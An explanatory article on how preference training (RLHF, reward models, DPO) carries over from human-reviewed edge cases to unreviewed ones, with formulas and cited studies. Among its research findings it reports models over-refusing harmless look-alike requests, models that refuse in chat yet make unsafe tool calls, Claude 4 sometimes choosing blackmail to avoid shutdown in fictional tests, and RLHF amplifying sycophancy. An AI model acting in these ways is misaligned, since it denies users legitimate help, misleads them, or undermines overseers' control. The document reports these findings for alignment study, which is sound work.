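# How far training on human-reviewed edge cases carries over to cases no one reviewed

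## How reviewed cases become model behaviour

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, and so to every possible answer to a request. Developers first train it on large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. This training alone does not make it answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous requests, so developers train it again on people's judgements of example answers. A reviewed case is a training example that a person, or an AI system used in place of one, has judged.

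Reviewers can look at tens of thousands of cases, but users can send an unlimited number of requests. Review is therefore worth little without transfer, which is a change that training causes in the model's behaviour on cases unlike those it was trained on. Reviewers focus much of their attention on edge cases, which are hard, disputed, or close to the line between two ways of handling a request. How far training on these cases carries over depends first on how a reviewer's judgement changes the model.

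### From two answers to a recorded choice

Nobody can write down what people want from an answer as a formula for a computer to optimise. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes using records of people's preferences instead. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey for statisticians with the same title, add that asking people to compare answers is practical because it is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch.

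The recipe that became standard comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked answers from models. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which consist of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better.

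MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers, contains the prompt "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One answer is a refusal, on the grounds that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal, and the other begins a list of ways to do it. Four paid annotators compared the answers in each pair in the dataset, marking either a tie or one answer as slightly or significantly better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the pet question to illustrate diverging preferences, which are pairs on which reviewers choose different answers.

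Suppose three of the four annotators favour the refusal. Developers commonly take the majority vote, so the training data contains only a prompt $x$, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$. It omits the fourth vote, the strength of each preference and the annotators' reasons, which nobody wrote down. For example, one annotator may object to hitting animals, while another merely finds the second answer badly informed.

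### The reward model

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to score answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. To get from recorded choices to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

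The left side is the probability that a reviewer prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The margin is the difference between the two scores, and a small margin means a near tie. A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance of preferring $y_1$, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs. If all four votes on the pet question enter as separate examples, the best-fitting margin is $\log 3$, about 1.1, where the formula gives the refusal a 75% chance. If only the majority label enters, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, and nothing in the record marks the pair as disputed. Either way, the formula assumes that the same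 scoring rule underlies every vote. Liu and colleagues describe this assumption in their survey and point out that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

The record also doesn't determine the level of the scores, because adding 10 to both answers' scores changes no probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same choices if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, $f(x)$. The vote on the pet question therefore ranks two answers to one prompt, but it doesn't establish that the winner is good, since both could be bad, or how it compares with an answer to another prompt.

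The reward model scores every answer from its features, including answers that no reviewer has compared. Developers typically build it by replacing a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number. The network represents each prompt and answer as a list of features, $\phi(x,y)$, which has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of these features, $\eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\eta$ is the list of weights. The list has no separate entry for the pet question, so weights that raise the refusing answer's score also raise the score of any other answer with the same features, on any topic. In practice, training changes the features as well as the weights, which makes the effect on other answers harder to predict.

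### Reinforcement learning against the score

In reinforcement learning the language model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The quantity that training maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's answers. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised.

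Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored every answer the language model tried, and no contractor had compared those answers. Training therefore relies on unreviewed cases well before release, because the reward model extrapolates from the contractors' comparisons and the language model learns from the extrapolated scores. The penalty on drift exists partly to keep the language model close to the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, as Rafailov and colleagues explain.

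### DPO: training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the objective above, for which the best possible model has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high-scoring answers; $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Solving for the score gives

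$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is far too expensive to compute, because it sums over all possible answers. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the score that DPO implies for an answer, which involves only the language model and its frozen copy:

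$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with this implied score in place of $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The average now runs over the recorded pairs. An answer's implied score is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if less probable.

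Before training on the pet question with $\beta = 0.1$, the model and its copy are identical, so both implied scores are 0 and the loss on the pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training makes the refusal ten times as probable as before and the complying answer a tenth as probable, the implied scores become about +0.23 and −0.23, the margin is 0.46, and the loss falls to 0.49.

At each step DPO raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The weight starts at one half. It approaches zero once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, and approaches one if the model ranks it wrongly by a wide margin, so training puts the most weight on the pairs the model still gets wrong. Basic DPO has no stage with unlabelled prompts, so any effect on other requests has to come through parameters that those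 requests share with the reviewed pairs.

### What one choice implies for other requests

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an approximate rule for that effect. If a model takes one small training step on prompt $x$ with answer $y$, the change in its probability of giving the same answer to a different prompt $x'$ is roughly proportional to $K(x',x)$, which measures how much parameter changes that affect the model's response to one prompt would also affect its response to the other. The rule applies directly to the first word or word-piece of an answer. This matters a good deal for refusals, because the opening of a reply tends to determine whether the rest refuses.

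Two cases can be similar to the model in this sense without seeming similar to a reviewer. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals written by an AI system, GPT-4o. The models also began refusing harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, a problem called over-refusal. One example was "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. The measured similarity between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes was high throughout training, so learning to refuse the harmful prompts also made the models refuse the look-alikes. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but preference training also works through shared parameters.

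For the pet question, a vote for the refusal is consistent with a rule against hurting animals. It is equally consistent with a rule against any request that mentions physical discipline, a habit of challenging a question's premise, or a preference for the better-written answer. If a history student asks how Victorian schools physically disciplined pupils, a model that learned the rule about animals would answer, while one that learned the rule about mentions of physical discipline would refuse. Neither this vote nor more votes on the same pair of answers can distinguish between these possibilities.

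How a model generalises from reviewed cases depends on its other training data and what it learned earlier. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showed this with a toy experiment about cheese. It first trained two models on different documents, one set explaining certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability and the other by pro-American values. It then fine-tuned both models on the same chats, which expressed those preferences. Each model generalised to the value in its own documents. The chats were demonstrations rather than reviewers' votes, but a vote contains, if anything, less information than a written answer.

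### Three meanings of "edge case"

People call a case hard for quite different reasons, and studies of "hard examples" often measure only one of them.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) use validation loss to measure how hard a case is for the model. They train a model with DPO on half of a dataset and compute its DPO loss on pairs from the other half. They also record the learned step, the point in training after which the implied margin on a held-out pair stays above 0.4. The two measures rank pairs very similarly, with correlations of about 0.93, and models learn the pairs in a stable order across different training samples. The preference labels came from AI judges, mainly GPT-4, so the measure does not capture human disagreement. Other work treats a small margin as the sign of difficulty, which is a different test because a confidently wrong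 model has a high loss but a wide margin in favour of the wrong response.

Reviewers may instead find a case hard and disagree about it. Cohen's kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that chance agreement. If two reviewers pick the same answer in 70 of 100 pairs and chance alone would produce 50 matches, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Using a version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight, Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, another human-labelled dataset. Both figures are low, and reviewers' preferences diverge in about 39% of MultiPref pairs.

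A case can also be hard to decide under the rules, because two rules conflict or because it is close to the limit of what a rule allows. The pet question is an example. A rule to answer the question asked supports giving the list, a rule against helping people hurt animals supports refusing, and "acceptable" could mean the user is asking about something mild, such as a tug on a lead.

Reviewers can disagree about a case that isn't near the boundary of any rule. Another MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Conversely, a guideline that tells reviewers to refuse everything in some category would produce unanimous votes even on cases right at the boundary.

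Pairs that are hard for the model are not necessarily hard for reviewers. The best evidence is a test by Zhang and colleagues of whether a small margin in a reward model flags the pairs on which human annotators disagree. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair above a randomly chosen agreed one, so 0.5 is guessing. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. A developer who sent small-margin pairs to extra reviewers would therefore catch no more disputed pairs than by choosing at random. Wrong labels alone do not explain why some pairs are hard for the model. Gao and colleagues found that performance fell when training reached the hardest pairs, even after they reversed the labels on the hardest 40%.

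### Four distances of transfer

New cases can differ slightly or greatly from the reviewed ones. The most similar, called in-distribution cases, come from the same source, such as MultiPref pairs that the developers held back from training. For example, a model that has learned from the pet question might be tested on another prompt about training a puppy, drawn from the same pool and judged by the same group of people.

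Tests that use new sources or new reviewers are further from the training data. They are the beginning of what researchers call out-of-distribution testing, where the test cases come from a different source than the training cases. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They also brought in contractors who had produced no training labels, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original contractors did. That result concerns average preference over ordinary requests, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that inputs on which people disagree about the right behaviour still needed study.

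Carrying over to new subject areas is a further step. InstructGPT could summarise and answer questions about computer code, and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. This was a qualitative probe, with no measured rate. For the pet question, the equivalent would be a request about disciplining children or restraining a patient.

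Training has to carry over furthest when a model moves to a new kind of activity, especially from chatting to using tools, where it issues commands that other software carries out. A model that has learned to refuse the pet question may still order a shock collar through a shopping tool. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) documents models that decline a request in words while making the forbidden tool call anyway. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the chat replies were refusals, and a program with fixed rules checked whether the tool calls were unsafe. Every model made unsafe calls on some of the requests it had refused in chat, from 10% of them for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low rate makes it look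 safer than it was, because it called a tool on only 11% of all the harmful requests and made an unsafe call every time it did. The tool versions also named specific tools in the prompt, so part of the difference between chat and tool use may come from the wording.

Those tests examined finished models and did not show what their training lacked. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic and know the training data, address this in *Teaching Claude Why*. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats without tools. In fictional tests with tools, the model sometimes chose blackmail to avoid a shutdown, which the researchers attribute largely to this gap in the training data. Their preference model, which served as the reward model, was also poorly calibrated on such situations, so it gave weak guidance where reviewed cases were lacking.

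Chat training can nevertheless change how a model uses tools. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on one set of chats, in which the assistant advises users facing ethical dilemmas, sharply reduced the misbehaviour with tools. In a small pilot with one training run per model, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found three combinations of model and training recipe in which learning to refuse in text also reduced harmful tool calls without disrupting the harmless behaviour tested. The same recipe did not work cleanly on every model.

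## What theory says about unseen cases

Experiments like these show whether training carried over in a particular test, but they don't give a general rule for when to expect it. Learning theorists start from assumptions about the reviewed pairs and derive how often a model trained on them will rank new pairs correctly. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar do this for reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. DPO uses the same loss with an implied score, so much of the reasoning applies to it too.

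### What a set of comparisons contains

Pukdee and colleagues begin with the records themselves, before assuming that any scores lie behind them. Take a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y$ and $y'$. Let $q_{\text{win}}$ be the probability that a record drawn at random shows $y$ beating $y'$ on that prompt, and $q_{\text{loss}}$ the probability that it shows the reverse. The records then imply a preference probability:

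$$\omega(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{q_{\text{win}}}{q_{\text{win}} + q_{\text{loss}}}$$

This is the share of the pair's appearances in which $y$ wins. For the refusal in the pet question, $\omega$ is 0.75 if all four votes enter the data and 1 if only the majority label does. For two answers that nobody compared, both terms in the denominator are zero, so $\omega$ is undefined. Any prediction about such a pair depends on an assumption that links it to reviewed pairs.

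The Bradley–Terry model links reviewed comparisons to unreviewed ones by giving each answer one score, so that the margins between scores add up. Suppose reviewers compare answer A with C, and C with B, but never A with B. If A beats C and C beats B 73% of the time each, both margins are 1. The margin between A and B is then 2, so A should beat B 88% of the time.

Scoring each answer also reduces the number of labels needed. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a scoring model with one that learns every pair separately, in a simple case where the true preferences follow scores. With $K$ possible answers and the same number of labels, the guaranteed limit on the largest error is about $\sqrt{K}$ times higher for the model without scores, because the scoring model learns about each answer from every comparison that involves it.

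*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that these inferences can be fragile. In its example, A beats C in 99% of comparisons and B beats C in 98%, which implies that A beats B about 67% of the time. Training never reproduces such figures exactly. If the model learns 98.01% for A against C, the implied chance that A beats B drops to 50%. If it learns 99.99%, the chance rises to 99.5% by the paper's formula, though the paper prints 96%. An error of about one percentage point on a reviewed pair can therefore change the prediction for an unreviewed pair from 67% to either a coin toss or near certainty. A dataset that contains only clear-cut cases is a poor guide to close ones, because beating a terrible answer is weak evidence about which of two decent answers is better.

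### When no set of scores fits

Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores fit the data exactly if the winning and losing answers to each prompt are drawn independently. This would happen if one model wrote all the winning answers and another wrote all the losing ones. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers.

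Common ways of building pairs break this independence. Editing a bad answer into a good one makes the good answer depend on the bad one. Best-of-N sampling also breaks it. A model writes N answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and that answer is paired with the worst or with a random one of the others. In the idealised version, where the judge never errs, the better answer wins every time, but no finite margin gives a probability of 1.

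Preferences can also run in a circle. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. No three scores can reproduce this, because each answer would need a higher score than the next. Training still returns some scores, and a decomposition of the loss shows which:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + Z\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

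$C$ and $Z$ do not depend on the scores. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted win rate for a pair is from the recorded one, and the average weights each pair by how often reviewers compared it. Minimising the loss therefore gives the Bradley–Terry model closest to the recorded preferences. If reviewers compared the three answers in the circle equally often, the closest fit gives them all the same score. Every prediction is then 50%, which is ten points off, and more votes won't reduce that error.

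When the scores can't fit every recorded rate, concentrating review on one kind of case, such as edge cases, improves the fit there and can worsen it elsewhere. If reviewers compared A with B far more often than the other pairs, the fitted rate would approach the recorded 60% for that pair but fall to about 45% for the other two, whose recorded rate is also 60%.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data that a program labeled using a known scoring rule. In one version, they added circular preferences that left the best-fitting scores unchanged. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about equally close to the target in both versions, but the average error in predicted win rates was 6.6 percentage points with the circular preferences and 2.8 without them.

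### The accuracy bound

Even when scores do fit, a reward model has to estimate them from a limited number of comparisons. It ranks two answers correctly whenever its error on their margin is smaller than the true margin. Accuracy on new pairs therefore depends on how wide the true margins are and how large the errors are. Connectivity, a measure of how well the compared answers cover the differences that matter at test time, controls the errors:

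$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{reviewed pairs}}\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test pairs}}\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two scoring rules that the model could learn, and $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_g$ are the margins they give to a pair. The numerator measures how much the two rules disagree on reviewed pairs, and the denominator measures how much they disagree on test pairs. The infimum ($\inf$) gives the worst case, where the rules disagree least on reviewed pairs relative to how much they disagree on test pairs.

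For example, refusing the pet question fits both the rule about hurting animals and the rule about any mention of physical discipline. If both rules give that refusal the same margin, the numerator is zero. They disagree about the history student's question, so the denominator is positive and connectivity is zero. Adding a reviewed pair of answers to the history question would raise connectivity.

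The bound on accuracy combines the two quantities:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\Delta_{r^*}| \ge k\big) - \frac{D \cdot \text{Comp}}{k^2\,\lambda}\right]$$

Here $\Delta_{r^*}$ is the true margin of a test pair, and $k$ is a threshold chosen to give the best guarantee. The first term is the share of test pairs with a true margin of at least $k$. The second is an upper limit on the share of test pairs where the model's error could reach $k$. $D$ is a constant, and Comp grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as reviewers add comparisons.

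Some invented numbers illustrate how the terms trade off. Suppose 70% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1, 95% have a margin of at least 0.2, and $D \cdot \text{Comp}/\lambda$ is 0.05. With $k = 1$, the bound guarantees 65% accuracy. With $k = 0.2$, the first term rises to 95%, but the second grows 25-fold to 125%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Halving connectivity lowers the guarantee at $k = 1$ from 65% to 60%. Accuracy is therefore hardest to guarantee on near ties, especially when coverage is poor.

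### Tests of margin and connectivity

In their other artificial experiments, Pukdee and colleagues used 16 items, each a list of 128 random numbers, and a small neural network as the true scoring rule. They first kept the true ranking but spaced the scores evenly, which widened the narrowest margins. A model trained on labels from these scores ranked pairs more accurately, especially when it had few comparisons. The gain was largest on the pairs whose original scores were closest.

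They then changed which answers appeared as losers. Connectivity was about 3.3 when the losers came evenly from all the answers. It fell to 0.03 when nearly all were very bad answers, and to 0.006 when nearly all were very good ones. Accuracy was poor at both extremes. This suggests that training mostly on obvious cases or mostly on close ones does not prepare a model for the full range. However, high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, and choosing losers to raise it helped only when the margins were already wide.

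The test on real data used four public preference datasets. The researchers trained a separate linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each, using features from a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four reward models on pairs from UltraFeedback. Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, labeled the test pairs, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model and not with people.

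| Training data | Who judged the training pairs | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People working with AI | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | Reddit voters | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the highest connectivity, while UltraFeedback has wider margins and the best accuracy. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have fairly wide margins but low connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the two datasets' focus on safety, since UltraFeedback consists of general instructions. If they are right, reviewing only safety cases is of limited help in ranking ordinary answers.

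Four datasets are weak evidence for a two-factor theory. PKU-SafeRLHF has a lower margin and lower connectivity than HH-RLHF but slightly higher accuracy, though the difference is within the noise. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because its training and test pairs came from the same source. By the definition above, connectivity between two large samples from one source should be near 1, yet the table lists about 0.0009 for UltraFeedback and a higher value for SHP. At best, the figures are probably useful for comparing datasets, not for measuring coverage directly.

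Developers often cannot improve margin and connectivity together. In a follow-up, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar show that generating more candidates per prompt widens the margins between winners and losers but lowers connectivity, because it leaves middling answers underrepresented. They recommend many candidates when labels are scarce and fewer when labels are cheap.

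### Why near ties are informative and unreliable

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reviewer picks the better answer about 55% of the time in a close preference pair with a margin of 0.2, and about 88% of the time in a clear one with a margin of 2.

Votes on the close pair measure the margin more precisely than votes on the clear one. Fisher information measures how much one vote reveals about the margin. For the Bradley–Terry model it equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the better answer wins. It is about 0.25 for the close pair and 0.10 for the clear one. After 100 independent votes on each pair, the typical error in the estimated margin, $1/\sqrt{100\,p(1-p)}$, is about 0.20 for the close pair and 0.31 for the clear one.

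But an error of 0.20 is as large as the close pair's margin, so about one time in six the estimate would put the worse answer ahead. For the clear pair, an error of 0.31 hardly matters next to a margin of 2. To be 95% sure that the majority favours the better answer, a developer needs about 270 independent votes on the close pair and 3 on the clear one. The number for close pairs follows from

$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\; p(1-p)}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

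and roughly quadruples each time the margin halves. *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) contains a guarantee for majority votes with the same scaling.

Real datasets have far fewer votes. With four reviewers, as in MultiPref, the majority would favour the better answer in the close pair only 39% of the time and the worse one 24% of the time, with ties making up the rest. *PieAPP* (2018), a project in which people compared distorted images, collected an unusually high 40 answers per comparison. That many answers estimate a preference probability to within 15 percentage points about 94% of the time, so the estimate for the close pair could still fall anywhere from 40% to 70%. Collecting 40 answers for all 77,280 training pairs would have been expensive, so the researchers inferred many of the training labels with a statistical model. They used only directly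 collected answers for the test set.

Edge cases are useful if training treats each vote as weak evidence. A reward model pools votes across pairs, so 270 different close pairs that all turn on the same feature could determine that feature's weight about as well as 270 votes on one pair. Treating a single vote as settled fact is risky because about 45% of single votes on such pairs favour the worse answer, and a flexible model can fit those mistakes one by one. Later experiments that train on easy or hard pairs test which effect is stronger in practice.

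### How much random error training can tolerate

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), Im and Li analyse DPO and related methods when some labels are wrong. They consider both a constant error probability $\varepsilon$ and one that depends on the true margin, so that near ties are mislabelled more often. They state their main result for the constant probability and show that it also holds, with small corrections, when the probability depends on the margin.

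Their setting is deliberately simple. The model chooses between two one-token answers, and its network represents each prompt as a point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Prompts for which one answer is right cluster around one direction, and prompts for which the other is right cluster around another. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. Training uses $N$ labelled examples and stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are far enough apart and

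$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

then, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the exponent is about −273 for $\gamma = 1$, and the error is negligible. For $\gamma = 0.1$ the exponent is only −3.9.

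A model can therefore learn tight, well-separated clusters even when many labels are wrong. For looser clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithms. Raising the error rate $\varepsilon$ from 10% to 40% multiplies this bound by 16. A dataset of only pairs like the close one above would have an error rate of 45%, which makes the bound 64 times what it is at 10%. At 50%, the labels are random and the model learns nothing from them.

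The theorem's conditions are much stricter than this summary suggests. It requires $\cos\phi$ to be below 1/5 and $\tan\phi$ to be at most $\sqrt{\log N}$, where $2\phi$ is the angle between the two cluster centres and $N$ is the number of examples. Read literally, both conditions can hold only with more than 26 billion examples. No real preference dataset is that large, so support for the practical lesson has to come from experiments.

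Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that a language model had written to express or reject particular attitudes. The statements came from an Anthropic evaluation dataset, and Im and Li flipped a chosen share of its labels. The model's features separated the two classes better in a set about willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents who cannot communicate) than in a set about the desire to remove safety precautions, and accuracy held up at higher error rates on the acausal trade set. Separation also depended on the model. On the safety set, it was 7.2 for an instruction-tuned Llama, 5.1 for the base model and 3.3 for a smaller one, and robustness to flipped labels followed the same order. The effect of labeling errors in a set of reviewed cases can therefore depend on which model is trained on them.

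Both the theorem and the experiments concern new examples from the same source as the training data. They show how well learning works on such examples despite random mistakes, but give no guarantee for a new subject or a move from chat to tool use.

### How a small bias becomes sycophancy

Random errors tend to cancel out as votes accumulate, but a preference that most reviewers share remains, and optimisation can amplify it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive when this happens for sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false.

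Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The ideal optimised model tilts the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO, so the change in the rate of agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\big)$$

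The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have a larger weight $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. Optimisation increases agreement when the covariance is positive and reduces it when the covariance is negative.

Suppose the reference model agrees with the false belief in 30% of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correcting one. This is the same margin as in the close pair above, so reviewers would choose the agreeing answer only 55% of the time. The optimised model agrees 34% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 76% with $\beta = 0.1$, and 96% with $\beta = 0.05$. Agreement rises this sharply because the margin is divided by $\beta$ before taking the exponential, so a preference barely noticeable in any one reviewer's choices can dominate the model's answers.

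The effect also depends on how often the reference model already agreed. If it agreed in only 1% of its answers, the same bias with $\beta = 0.1$ would raise that to about 7%. The bias does the most damage where the model is already undecided, as it is in many edge cases.

To trace the reward back to the reviewers, Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds of the agreeing answer winning, over pairs that set an agreeing answer against a correcting one:

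$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}} \mid x)}{P(y_{\text{correct}} \succ y_{\text{agree}} \mid x)}\right]$$

If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and labels are unlimited, $B(x)$ equals the average lead of agreeing answers in the learned reward. A positive value means that weak optimisation increases sycophancy. The overall win rate of agreeing answers does not determine the sign. For example, if agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, they win 54% overall, but $B(x)$ is about −0.09. It is negative because the few firm rejections of agreeing answers outweigh the many mild preferences for them.

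This bias can carry over to user beliefs that no reviewer saw. Reviewers might favour answers that agree with the user, both when the user supports a policy and when the user opposes it. Balancing the dataset across the two sides would not remove that pattern, because the favoured answers on both sides agree with the user. A reward model that learns to score agreement highly would do so on other topics too.

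The researchers then checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers under different instructions. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. Correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40%.

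On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, picking the highest-scoring of several answers from a separate model increased sycophancy as the number of answers grew, while on the other prompts it reduced sycophancy. This is good evidence that the sign of the reward gap predicts the direction of the change. The size of the gap is less certain, because the instructions may have changed the answers' tone or length as well as their agreement, and the researchers did not control for either.

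The average gap is also an unreliable guide under strong optimisation, because exponential weights favour extreme scores. If a few correcting answers score very highly, weak optimisation can increase sycophancy while strong optimisation reduces it. In principle, a developer could prevent the increase by penalising agreement in the reward on prompts that contain a false belief. That requires a detector of agreement that stays accurate on new prompts, which is another transfer problem.

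### Which assumptions real training breaks

All these results rest on a simplified picture of reviewers. They mostly assume that reviewers share one scoring rule and that their votes differ only by chance. Hidden differences between reviewers can make the fitted scores a compromise that matches nobody's preferences. The scores can also mislead when the model fits the votes poorly. In an example constructed by Shapira and colleagues, the reviewers' bias statistic is positive (+0.32), but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives agreeing answers a lower average score.

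The accuracy bound also needs a known set of test cases, because connectivity compares the reviewed pairs with those cases. Developers don't know what users will ask, and training changes the answers the reward model has to score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, makes the related point that in later rounds of review, the optimised model changes which comparisons arise. A reward model could cover the differences among the old model's answers and still be inaccurate on the new model's answers.

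The proofs also simplify how models are trained. The sycophancy analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and an exact optimum, and real training has neither. Im and Li's analysis covers only fixed datasets and a limited number of steps, so it leaves out training in which feedback arrives as the model changes.

Connectivity is a worst case over every rule the model could learn. A larger network can learn more rules, so making a model more flexible can only lower connectivity or leave it unchanged. In real training, what the model learned earlier makes some of the rules that fit the reviewed cases more likely than others, and nothing deliberately selects the worst one. This is how identical chats about cheese could lead Anthropic's two models to different values. None of these bounds accounts for that earlier training, so they cannot predict which rule a particular model will learn.

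## Tests on unseen prompts, datasets and reviewers

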